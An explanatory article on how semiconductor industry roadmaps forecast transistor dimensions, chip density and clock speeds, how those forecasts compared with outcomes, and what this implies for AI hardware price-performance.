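# Forecasts of AI hardware price-performance and how past roadmaps fared

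## What is a hardware forecast, and how can it be scored?

A hardware forecast is a prediction of how fast, small or cheap computing hardware will be at some future date. The chip industry has used such forecasts since 1965, and equipment suppliers, governments and research laboratories plan around them. More recently, people who estimate when powerful AI will arrive have begun using them too. Training an AI system takes a vast amount of arithmetic, so the arrival date depends partly on what that arithmetic costs.

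### The quantities

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. These figures mean little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number, because a chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, and a common 16-bit format has about three. Physics simulations often need 64 bits, but AI models can work with 16.

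Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prices Nvidia's B200, a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work), at $40,000 for 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That comes to 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about $18 per TFLOP/s. The other common measure is total FLOP per dollar. If the same chip ran at peak speed for four years, each dollar of its price would buy roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Real workloads use only part of the peak speed, and electricity costs extra, so a total-FLOP figure depends on more assumptions than a FLOP/s figure does.

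Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, concerns how many components fit on a chip. The industry's planning document, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), or ITRS, gives a doubling time of 18 months for this number. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002), written by six ITRS contributors, gives a range of 18 months to two years. Cost per component also fell for decades, but Moore's law is only about component counts, so a forecast of transistor numbers can come true while a forecast of FLOP/s per dollar fails.

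A node is a generation of chip manufacturing. It was originally defined by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the chip's tightest layer. Each new node shrank the half-pitch to about 0.7 times its previous length, which roughly halved the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Companies later chose node names to suit themselves. Paolo Gargini, who has chaired the industry roadmap for most of its life, complains that they "largely abused" the definition. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), he puts the most advanced chips of that year at about 12 nm by the original definition, while the industry was talking about 5, 3 and 2 nm.

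### Four things called forecasts

Some published dates are targets rather than forecasts. In April 1991, a US government advisory committee brought nearly 100 people to North Carolina for a project called MicroTech 2000. Spencer and Seidel write in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the goal was a one-gigabit memory chip with 0.12-micron features by 2000, deliberately ahead of forecasts at the time. Nineteen months later, about 200 people from the semiconductor industry and its research partners drew up a 15-year roadmap based on historical trends, which put that chip in 2004. The two dates do not conflict, because the first group asked what a special effort could achieve, while the second asked what the industry would need if it kept to its usual pace.

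A vendor promise is narrower, covering one company's own product with a stated speed and year. The company has good information because it knows its designs better than any outsider and controls the budget. But it also wants to keep its customers, and it chooses the benchmark and numerical precision for the quoted speed.

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend without inside knowledge by collecting past prices and speeds, fitting a curve and extending it. Zheng and colleagues did this with data-centre GPUs and found that the price of a 16-bit TFLOP/s fell by about 30% a year. When they measured the same chips at the lowest precision each supports, the price fell by 41% a year, because every new short number format brings a sudden drop in price per operation.

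The fourth kind is a model parameter, a rate used in a larger calculation. To estimate when generating an AI image afresh will become cheaper than keeping it on disk, Zheng and colleagues extended their 30% yearly fall from 2025 to 2045. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive based on when the computation to train it becomes affordable, has a similar parameter. People can use a parameter without firmly believing it, but the result still depends on it. Over 20 years, a 30% yearly fall cuts the price by a factor of about 1,250, while a 41% yearly fall cuts it by a factor of about 38,000.

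### Who wrote the industry roadmap

Most of the older forecasts come from a single line of documents that goes back to SEMATECH, a consortium that the US government and 14 chip companies formed in 1987 to win back ground lost to Japan, and to planning workshops held in 1987 and 1988. When the committee behind MicroTech 2000 was finishing its work, it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, to take over. Gordon Moore then chaired a workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992, which produced what became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. New editions came out in 1994 and 1997, each looking 15 years ahead. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the roadmapping cost about $1 million a year.

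By then much of the industry was outside the United States. In April 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the ITRS. Full revisions appeared in odd-numbered years until 2013, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*. Lighter updates came out in the years between, though the 2002 update still changed over 100 tables, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003). Volunteers wrote the roadmap, 839 of them for the 2001 edition. A little over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others for equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. Working groups wrote the chapters on topics such as lithography and testing, while a small international committee set the headline numbers that the chapters had to fit.

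The ITRS ended with its 2015 edition. Gargini describes a natural evolution in which phone and computer companies came to drive the industry and some people felt that it no longer needed the roadmap. Thomas Conte, vice-chair of the successor roadmap, writes more bluntly in an abstract for *Invited Speakers* that the sponsor ended the effort. The engineering society IEEE launched that successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in May 2016. Its first full edition came out in 2017, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists others for 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, with updates in most of the years between. The latest is the 2025 Update.

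### What the red cells meant

The core of every ITRS edition is a set of tables, with years across the top and technical requirements down the side. A white cell meant that manufacturers knew how to meet the requirement and were already optimising the method. Yellow meant that a manufacturable solution was known. Red meant that nobody knew one, and people called a line of red cells across a table the "Red Brick Wall". In the 2001 edition, most of the red cells fell within the next five years.

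The 2001 roadmap acknowledged that red covered two different opinions. The experts expected the industry to reach some red values eventually, perhaps late, though they had little confidence in any method then available. They thought other red values would never be reached, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. The roadmap also warned that readers tended to treat every number as on its way to production, whatever its colour, and called this a serious mistake.

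A missed roadmap date should count less against the people who wrote it than a missed forecast, because a target does not have to be what they expect. A committee can set a goal that it gives a 40% chance, and it is then more likely to fall short than to succeed. The roadmap's headline numbers were deliberately ambitious. The 2001 ITRS describes them as a "top-down business incentive", meant to offset the caution of the working groups. A year earlier the committee had considered three scenarios for shrinking memory chips and built its tables on the most aggressive, according to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000). In 1994 the participants assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts objected, but nobody could agree on how fast a slowdown should be.

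Targets also change what happens. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and US agencies used it in deciding what research to fund. If a red cell prompts research that removes the obstacle, it will later look like a false alarm. Gargini credits the ITRS with prompting the research that led to a replacement for the transistor's insulating layer, which was becoming too thin to stop current leaking through. The replacement went into manufacturing in 2007.

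This defence has limits, because the same 2001 document calls its dates "current best estimates" of when each technology would enter production, and IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* introduces the newer roadmap as "a set of predictions". Both roadmaps are therefore at least partly forecasts. A miss in a white cell is hard to excuse, while one in a red cell mainly confirms that the problem was as hard as the colour indicated. Anyone who copied a red cell's number into a model as the expected outcome made the larger mistake.

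### Doubling times, and a common slip

Forecasters quote progress either as a doubling time or as a yearly percentage. If price-performance doubles every T years, it multiplies by 2^(1/T) each year. A doubling time of two years gives 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or growth of 41% a year. Yearly growth of r implies a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + r). The price of a given level of performance falls by 1 − 2^(−1/T) a year, which is always a smaller percentage than the growth in price-performance.

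| Doubling time (years) | Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Yearly fall in price per FLOP | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1,024× |
| 1.5 | 59% | 37% | 102× |
| 2 | 41% | 29% | 32× |
| 2.5 | 32% | 24% | 16× |
| 3 | 26% | 21% | 10× |
| 5 | 15% | 13% | 4× |

It is a mistake to treat the two percentage columns as interchangeable. When a price falls by 30%, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43%. At that yearly rate, the price halves in about 1.9 years. If FLOP per dollar instead rises by 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years. Even Spencer and Seidel, both senior figures at SEMATECH, describe the industry's progress as either a 30% yearly reduction in the cost of components or a 30% yearly increase in complexity, as if the two were the same. Over the 15 years that a roadmap covers, the yearly reduction compounds to a factor of about 210 and the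 yearly increase to about 51.

Fitted rates need a different kind of check, because they depend on which chips are included. Zheng and colleagues put the price of a 16-bit TFLOP/s at $92 for Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, and roughly $18 for the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024. Those two chips alone imply that the price fell about 21% a year and halved about every three years, while the fit through all the GPUs gives a halving time of about two years. Both calculations are valid, but the first depends entirely on the two chips chosen.

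### Years late and doublings short

A forecast can be scored by its error in date or its error in level. Error in date is the year the hardware reached the forecast level minus the year the forecaster gave, so a positive number means the hardware arrived late. Error in level is the ratio of the actual level to the forecast level in the forecast year. This ratio is often easier to use when expressed in doublings. For example, hardware at a quarter of the forecast level is two doublings short.

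Suppose that in 2020 a dollar buys 10 billion FLOP/s, and a forecaster expects this to double every two years and reach 40 billion in 2024. When 2024 comes, a dollar buys 20 billion. The error in level is a ratio of 0.5, or one doubling short. The actual pace has been one doubling in four years, and if it continues, 40 billion arrives in 2028 and the error in date is four years. The conversion is

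years late = doublings short × actual doubling time.

The formula must use the actual doubling time from the forecast year onward. With the forecaster's doubling time of two years, the result is only two years, which is the time between 2022, when the forecast curve passed 20 billion, and 2024, when the hardware was at that level. People call both figures "years behind", and the more optimistic the forecast was, the more they differ.

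Whether the error in date or the error in level is more useful depends on the quantity being forecast. A quantity that falls one doubling short of its forecast is about a year late if it doubles every year, but about a decade late if it doubles every ten years. If growth stops, as it nearly did for processor clock speeds, the error in date is no longer useful and only the error in level is left. For a one-off event, such as the first machine to reach a given speed, often only the date can be compared.

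A forecast date can be scored only if everyone agrees on what counts as arrival. The ITRS committee defined arrival as 10,000 chips a month from production equipment, with a second company starting production within three months. A scorer who counted a laboratory demonstration or a press release instead would date the same technology earlier. Node names are also ambiguous. A roadmap's date for a 5 nm half-pitch was a far bolder forecast than a company's date for a chip it would sell as "5 nm".

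## How accurate were the roadmaps on transistor size and density?

The industry roadmaps forecast the spacing of a chip's wires quite well but the length of its transistor gates badly. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and gate length is roughly how far current travels underneath it. A shorter gate made the transistor switch faster, while a smaller half-pitch (half the distance between the centers of neighboring wires) let designers pack more transistors onto a chip.

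### Dates that kept moving forward

The 1994 US roadmap assumed that features would shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years. At that pace, they would go from 350 nm in 1995 to 100 nm in 2007, through the rounded sizes of 250, 180 and 130 nm. Manufacturers went faster, taking one such step every two years according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002).

The committee responded by bringing its dates forward. *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002) lists the changes between the 1999 and 2001 editions of the ITRS. The 1999 edition forecast a half-pitch of 130 nm in 2002 and 100 nm in 2005. In the 2001 edition, the committee counted 130 nm as already reached and moved 100 nm up to 2003. It brought gate length forward much further, moving a 25 nm gate from about 2013 to 2007, partly because manufacturers had begun to trim gates after printing them, which made the finished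 gates shorter. For 2005, the 1999 edition forecast a gate length of 65 nm, while the 2001 edition forecast 45 nm as printed and 32 nm after trimming.

The 2001 committee forecast that mass-produced transistors would have a finished gate of 9 nm in 2016, even though it assumed a slower, three-year cycle after 2005. The smallest experimental transistor at the time had an 8 nm gate, and Gargini and Doering noted that nobody had yet shown its special structure to be practical for fast chips.

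### How the forecasts scored

Most of the outcomes in the table below come from Allan's 2010 slides, *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*, which give half-pitches and gate lengths by year as the ITRS committee saw them in 2009. For 2016, the chip-industry site SemiWiki put the gates in "16 nm" and "14 nm" phone chips at about 34 nm, and *Looking to the Future* gives the size and transistor count of Nvidia's P100 GPU. The IRDS gate lengths come from *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025), which reproduces the requirements in force at the time.

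| Roadmap | Forecast | Outcome or later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 US roadmap | Half-pitch of about 100 nm in 2007 | 68 nm (memory) | About three years early |
| 1999 ITRS | Half-pitch of 70 nm in 2008 | 59 nm (memory) | About one year early |
| 1999 ITRS | Gate of 45 nm in 2008 | 47 nm printed, 29 nm finished | On time or early, depending on the measure |
| 2001 ITRS | Half-pitch of 65 nm in 2007 | 68 nm (memory), 76 nm (logic) | Up to a year late |
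| 2001 ITRS | Finished gate of 25 nm in 2007 | 32 nm | Almost four years late, on the 2009 projection |
| 2001 ITRS | Finished gate in 2016 of 9 nm (fast chips) or 11 nm (low-power chips) | About 34 nm in phones | Missed by a factor of three |
| 2009 ITRS | About 16 billion transistors on at most 260 mm² in 2016 | 15 billion on 610 mm² | Count nearly met, density 60% short |
| 2015 ITRS | Gates stop shrinking by 2021 | IRDS lists 14 nm for 2025 and 12 nm for 2031 | Probably too early |
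| Recent IRDS | Gate of 12 nm in 2031 and in 2037 | | Not yet due |

The 2001 half-pitch forecast holds up even when extended beyond its last year. It gave 22 nm for 2016, and continuing its three-year cycle gives 18 nm in late 2017 and 12 nm in 2021. In September 2020, EDACafe (2020) reported that the industry was barely in the 18 nm generation by the IRDS's own measure, and Gargini estimated that it would reach 12 nm in 2023. After two decades, the industry was two or three years behind the forecast.

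Gates shrank less than forecast. Phone chips had 34 nm gates in 2016, and because phones use low-power transistors, the fair comparison is with the low-power forecast of 11 nm. The 2001 edition expected low-power chips to pass 34 nm in 2006 or 2007. Expressing the error in years makes little sense for the 9 nm forecast, because the current IRDS forecasts no gates shorter than 12 nm.

The roadmap's 2009 edition listed a high-performance processor with 2 billion transistors for that year, and Intel planned to start producing its first 2-billion-transistor chip in early 2010. The committee expected the count to double every two years until 2013 and every three years after that, which gives about 16 billion in 2016. Nvidia's P100 almost matched this, but on a chip more than twice the size the roadmap allowed. The roadmap implied at least 62 million transistors per square millimetre, and the P100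 had 25 million. Some of the gap arises because the roadmap's processor carries more on-chip memory than a GPU, and memory is denser than logic. In the 2001 edition, memory had about 12 times as many transistors per unit area as logic.

### Why gate length stalled

A very short gate has trouble shutting off the current, so the transistor leaks when it should be off. In the tables that Kahng reproduces, the 2001 committee allowed leakage in fast transistors to rise from 0.01 microamps per micrometre of transistor width in 2001 to 10 in 2016. The 2009 edition instead held leakage at 0.1 in every year, the level the 2001 tables gave for 2004, when the gate was supposed to be 37 nm long. Allowing more leakage probably caused much of the miss, since the short gates forecast for later years came with leakage that the committee later ruled out.

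The roadmap's colour coding gave some warning, as the cells for the thickness of the gate's insulating layer turned red in 2005, according to Gargini and Doering. By 2009 the committee had scaled back its forecast. It kept gate length flat for 2008 and 2009, then projected that it would shrink to 0.7 times its previous length every 3.8 years, and relied on new materials and structures to improve performance.

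The properties of silicon make gates much shorter than 10 nm difficult but not impossible. In *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026) calculate that a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick works with gates down to about 12 nm. They work at imec, a Belgian research institute that publishes its own chip roadmaps. Gates much shorter than 10 nm need silicon less than 3 nm thick, in which electrons tunnel through the barrier more readily and move less freely. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes silicon transistors with gates as short as 6 nm, which its researchers made in the laboratory in 2024. Gates under 10 nm were thus still a research result eight years after the 2001 edition's date for mass production.

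### Node names and real dimensions

Memory makers kept naming their nodes after the half-pitch, but processor makers did not. In Allan's slides, the "45 nm" node of 2007 has a half-pitch of 76 nm, the "32 nm" node of 2009 has 54 nm, and the "22 nm" node planned for 2011 has 38 nm. Each name is about 0.6 times the half-pitch, so the names understated the half-pitch but correctly showed how fast it was shrinking.

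Node names no longer match the metal half-pitch. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* puts the tightest metal pitch now in standard use at 24 to 26 nm, a half-pitch of 12 to 13 nm, while "2 nm" chips are in mass production. Between "22 nm" and "2 nm", the number in the name shrank by a factor of 11 and the half-pitch by a factor of three.

The industry was slightly behind the 2001 roadmap on half-pitch and about a decade behind on gate length. Judged by node names alone, it would appear to have beaten the roadmap, which scheduled 22 nm for 2016. By then, phones with "16 nm" and "14 nm" chips were already on sale.

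A node's dimensions can also change over much shorter periods while its name stays the same. An earlier imec roadmap, which Samavedam presented in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, gave the "2 nm" node a gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) of 42 to 45 nm and a metal pitch of 20 to 22 nm. Imec's 2026 roadmap has a gate pitch of 48 nm at that node, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. With today's metal pitch, a rectangle one gate pitch wide and one metal pitch high covers roughly 30% more area than planned.

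Density can still improve when these lengths barely change. Designers assemble logic from small blocks called standard cells. As SemiWiki explains, a cell's width depends on the gate pitch, and its height is the metal pitch times the number of wiring tracks that run across it. Reducing the tracks from nine to six cuts the cell's area by a third without making any feature smaller, although it leaves less room for the transistors. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) notes that companies had not agreed on node names, so it labels each generation by its gate pitch, metal pitch and number of stacked tiers.

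### Forecasts that shrinking would end

The 2013 ITRS projected that gate length would keep falling throughout the forecast period, but the 2015 edition projected that it would stop falling within about five years. Semiconductor Digest gives the date as 2020, while MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) gives 2021 and explains that further shrinking would cost more than it was worth. The 2015 edition projected that density would keep rising through stacking. That edition was not entirely consistent, since its chapter on transistors, ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), still projected gates below 10 nm for 2023 to 2030.

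Later forecasts postponed the end of transistor shrinking. A white paper for the first IRDS expected conventional shrinking to continue until about 2024, according to Design-Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. It put the minimum gate length at about 12 nm and the minimum gate pitch at 24 nm. The 2020 edition expected the shrinking of pitches to level off around 2028, with no room for further two-dimensional shrinking after 2031. It gave the same minimum gate length but a minimum gate pitch of 38 nm, because the electrical contact between neighbouring gates needs about 14 nm of width. The end date moved later even though the committee now saw less room for shrinking, which suggests that the delay came more from slower progress than from any new room to shrink. A change in any such date, including the GPU model's prediction of a stop between 2027 and 2035, could reflect either cause, so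 it is important to check which one applies.

Manufacturers meanwhile changed the transistor's shape. In the older flat design, the gate sat on top of the silicon. They then raised the silicon into a thin fin with the gate on three sides, which controls leakage better. In the next design, gate-all-around, the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. The 2015 ITRS forecast that the industry would start moving to this design around 2019, as HPCwire reported. Samsung shipped it first, but only in low volume, and high-volume production was planned for 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Gargini's 2023 editorial put the transition in 2024 or 2025. The industry therefore moved to the predicted design about five years later than the 2015 ITRS forecast.

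The committees also lowered their targets for each new node. In 2015 the target was to cut the area of a circuit by more than 50% and the cost of a chip by 35–40%. By 2020 the IRDS had lowered these targets to 30% and 15%, and it forecast that the area of a complete chip would fall by only 20% per node until 2025. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has reported a smaller reduction. According to Semiconductor Digest, the company's "2 nm" process has just over 1.15 times the density of its "3 nm" process, which amounts to about 13% less area.

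### What the roadmaps now project

The IRDS requirements reproduced in *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* list a gate length of 14 nm in 2025 and 12 nm in both 2031 and 2037. The node names for those three years are "2 nm", "10 Å" (1 nm) and "5 Å" (0.5 nm). From 2025 to 2037, the length in the node name falls by 75%, while the gate length falls by 14%.

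Most of the gain is supposed to come from the complementary FET, or CFET, which the IRDS expects to be in use by 2031. Chips use two complementary types of transistor that normally sit side by side, and a CFET stacks them. Xi and colleagues note that this can double density without shrinking any feature.

*System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies from Cell Parasitics* (2026) draws on the 2024 IRDS and other literature to compare a gate-all-around node called A10 with its CFET successor, A7. The gate pitch falls from 46 to 44 nm, the metal pitch from 20 to 18 nm and the cell height from 4 to 3.5 tracks. Multiplied together, these changes reduce cell area by 25%, while the narrower gate pitch alone would reduce it by only 4%. Both gate pitches are well above the 38 nm at which the 2020 IRDS projected that shrinking would stop.

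Imec's roadmap is similar, with gate pitch staying at 42 nm from A10 through A5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Imec has already delayed its stacked transistors, called CFETs. An earlier roadmap introduced them at A10 in 2028, but the newer one introduces them at A7, which Wccftech dates to 2034. The more optimistic density forecasts depend on CFETs. SemiWiki's outlook for 2034 goes as high as about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, but it also assumes new channel materials.

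### What the density was worth to AI chips

More transistors help an AI chip only to the extent that arithmetic is what slows it down. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates the benefit of moving a chip of about 800 mm² from 12 nm to 3 nm without redesigning it. The method is to divide the running time of a typical workload into three shares, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the chip) or latency (waiting on small operations) is the bottleneck, and to speed up each share separately:

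speedup = 1 / (bandwidth share / 1 + arithmetic share / 14.5 + latency share / s)

The arithmetic speedup of 14.5 is the product of 6.7 times as much arithmetic hardware in the same area and circuits that switch about 2.2 times as fast. Bandwidth gets no speedup, because designers can attach faster memory to old and new chips alike. The latency speedup, s, depends on how much the extra chip area helps, and taking the square root of 6.7 gives 2.6. For large language models, the article uses shares of 64% arithmetic, 26% bandwidth and 10% latency. Dividing each share by its speedup gives 0.044, 0.26 and 0.039, and the reciprocal of their sum is an overall speedup of 2.9. Three node generations would conventionally give a factor of eight. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the same method gives a speedup of 1.45.

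The model predicted that the language model BERT would run 2.3 times faster on Nvidia's A100 GPU than on the earlier V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1. Its predictions were also too high for most of the other workloads, so it does not seem to understate the gains. The result depends heavily on the mix of work. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and bandwidth the rest, the formula would give 6.2. Actual AI chips have also improved by more than 2.9 times over this period, because designers added memory bandwidth and shorter number formats, which the calculation leaves out by design.

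Price-performance also depends on the cost of the silicon. According to the article, a 3 nm wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut chips, costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm wafer. If the chip size and the share of working chips stay the same, 2.9 times the performance for 2.62 times the price is a gain of only about 11% in performance per dollar of silicon.

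## Why did the roadmaps expect clock speeds that never came?

Smaller transistors switch faster, so the roadmap committees expected processors to speed up as their parts shrank. They tracked this with clock frequency, the rate of the regular pulse that keeps a processor's circuits in step. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion pulses per second. In 2001 the ITRS committee forecast that the fastest clocks would rise from 1.684 GHz that year to 6.739 GHz in 2007 and 28.751 GHz in 2016. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 GHz, below the forecast for 2007.

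### Forecast clocks and real ones

The 2001 forecasts below come from tables that Kahng reproduced in 2002, and the later ones from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

| Year | 2001 ITRS (GHz) | 2007 ITRS (GHz) | A leading processor on sale (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | | 2.0 (Intel Pentium 4) |
| 2004 | 4.0 | | 3.8 (Intel Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 (IBM Power6) |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 (IBM z196) |
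| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 (IBM zEC12) |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 (IBM z13) |
| 2022 | | 14.3 | 5.7 (AMD Ryzen 9 7950X) |

Processor clock speeds started out ahead of the 2001 forecast and were still close to it in 2004, but by 2016 they were two and a half doublings short. The table makes the later years look better than they should because it includes IBM's expensive server and mainframe chips. The Power6, for instance, went on sale in June 2007 in servers that started at $60,000 (Baas, 2007). The top clock speed of Intel's mainstream chips fell from 3.8 GHz in the Pentium 4 to 3.3 GHz in its successor Penryn, according to *The Technology Roadmap* (Kahng, 2010). The most recent desktop figures are also brief peaks on one or two cores. Even with those peaks, clock speeds grew only 2.5% a year, from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 6.2 GHz in 2024.

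### How the committee calculated the clock

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) sets out the simple model behind the forecast. Between one clock pulse and the next, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic circuits, so the clock period depends on the number of circuits in the chain and the speed of each one.

Engineers measure the chain in fanout-of-4 inverter delays, or FO4. An inverter is the simplest logic circuit, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. One FO4 is the time an inverter takes to drive a load four times its own input capacitance, which is the load of four identical inverters. The unit is handy because a new generation of transistors shortens the FO4 itself, while the number of FO4s in a given circuit, such as an adder, stays roughly the same. The model is then

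clock frequency = 1 / (FO4s per clock period × duration of one FO4).

Until then, maximum clock speeds had doubled with every generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and designers contributed another 1.4 by lengthening the processor's pipeline so that each clock period contained fewer FO4 delays. A pipeline works like an assembly line, where each stage does part of the work on an instruction and passes it on at the next clock pulse. Dividing the same work among more stages leaves each stage with less to do, so the pulses can come faster. The chapter's example is a fall from 32 FO4 delays at the 180 nm node to 26 at 130 nm. That is a factor of only 1.23, so this source of speed may already have been weakening.

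The published clock speeds are easy to reproduce. The chapter equates one FO4 with about 14 times the basic transistor delay in the ITRS device tables, and Kahng's slides give that delay as 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for 2001 and 0.66 for 2007. One FO4 therefore lasts 22.8 picoseconds in 2001 and 9.2 in 2007. A clock period of 26 FO4s in 2001 gives 1.69 GHz, and one of 16 FO4s in 2007 gives 6.76 GHz, both within 1% of the table.

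Of the fourfold rise in clock speed forecast for 2001 to 2007, faster transistors contributed a factor of 2.5 and shorter pipeline stages a factor of 1.6. The committee assumed no further gains from shortening pipeline stages after 2007. The remaining rise, to 28.8 GHz in 2016, was to come entirely from transistors getting about 17% faster each year.

### The limit on pipelines

The committee had good reasons to stop at 16 FO4s. Every pipeline stage needs a circuit to hold its result until the next clock pulse, and the common type, a flip-flop, takes 2 to 3 FO4s. A 3-FO4 flip-flop takes 12% of a 26-FO4 period, but would take 38% of an 8-FO4 period. Circuits also cannot generate clean clock pulses with a period below 6 to 8 FO4s. The limit that applied first was the time needed to add two 64-bit numbers or fetch data from the nearest on-chip memory. Each takes around 14 to 16 FO4s, and a processor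 does both constantly.

Two years later, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) lowered the floor to 12 FO4s, citing advances in circuit design. If nothing else changed, this would raise the 2016 forecast from 28.8 to about 38 GHz. *System Drivers* (2005) kept the same floor, which implies about 70 GHz by 2020 with clocks still growing by 17% a year.

Designers moved to shorter pipelines in the mid-2000s. Intel stretched its pipeline to 31 stages in the 2004 version of the Pentium 4, then cut it to 14 in the Core 2 of 2006. In his talk *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, Sam Naffziger, then a senior engineer at the chip maker AMD, credits the move to moderate pipelines with roughly doubling power efficiency.

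Pipelines explain only part of the error. Kahng's slides include a scenario from the 2000 roadmap update in which clocks gained speed only from shorter gates. It gave 3.4 GHz in 2005, 4.8 GHz in 2008 and 9.6 GHz in 2014. The forecast was close at first, as the fastest real processors ran at about 3.8 GHz in 2005 and 5 GHz in 2008. By 2014 it was too high by a factor of about 1.7, because something was stopping designers from using the speed their transistors offered.

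### Dennard scaling and the power wall

That something was heat. A chip uses energy whenever its transistors charge and discharge the small capacitances of the gates and wires around them. This is its dynamic power, and Naffziger gives the standard formula:

dynamic power = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the capacitance that switches in a typical cycle. Chips also lose power through leakage, and a little more when both halves of a circuit are briefly on at the same time.

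In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Multiplying every length and the voltage by 0.7 makes the transistor switch 1.43 times as fast, use half the power and take up half the area, so power per square millimetre stays the same. The industry relied on this rule, now called Dennard scaling, for decades. The table shows what one generation of shrinking does to a chip of fixed size, first under Dennard's rule and then with the voltage unchanged.

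| Change over one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× |
| Clock frequency | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Power per transistor | 0.49× | 1× |
| Transistors on the chip | 2.04× | 2.04× |
| Power of the whole chip | 1× | 2.04× |

If voltage stays fixed, a chip that draws 100 W will draw 204 W after one generation and 850 W after three. Because of this limit, known as the power wall, a designer who has to stay at 100 W can use all the extra transistors only by running them at about 70% of the old clock speed.

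The industry had been departing from Dennard's rule well before clock speeds stalled. The 2001 ITRS chapter notes that voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 times its previous value per generation, instead of 0.7, while clock speeds had doubled instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 × 2.04 = 2.06, so power doubled with each generation even though voltage was still falling. This was manageable for some years because chips had started at only a few watts. An experimental IBM processor of about 2000 already drew 112 W at 1.15 GHz, and IBM attributed the limit on higher speeds to heat.

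Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which raises leakage exponentially. In the 2001 device tables in Kahng's slides, the supply voltage for fast processors falls from 1.2 V in 2001 to 0.4 V in 2016, and the threshold falls from 0.19 V to 0.003 V. A transistor with a threshold that close to zero barely turns off. By 2007 the ITRS committee had raised the 2016 supply voltage to 0.8 V, and it did not expect fast processors to reach 0.5 V until after 2022. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the same switching takes four times as much energy at 0.8 V as at 0.4 V.

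By then leakage was already a large part of a processor's power use. In his 2010 lecture, Kahng gave a rough figure of 30 W out of 100 W. The fastest chips also tend to leak the most, so a manufacturer cannot simply pick them out. Naffziger shows chips of a single design whose top speeds differ by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage differs by more than a factor of three.

Raising the voltage allows a faster clock, but power use rises proportionally more. One AMD processor in Naffziger's talk used about 55 W at 1.8 GHz and 1.20 V, and about 95 W at 2.6 GHz and 1.40 V, so a 44% faster clock required 73% more power.

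### The 2007 revision

In the 2007 edition, the committee started its forecast at 4.7 GHz, about half of what the 12-FO4 floor implied for that year at the transistor speeds planned in 2001. It also cut the forecast growth in clock speeds from about 17% to 8% a year, although it still wanted transistors to get 17% faster each year. A note in the ITRS tables explains that clocks had recently slowed and that designers would have to give up speed to keep each chip under 200 W.

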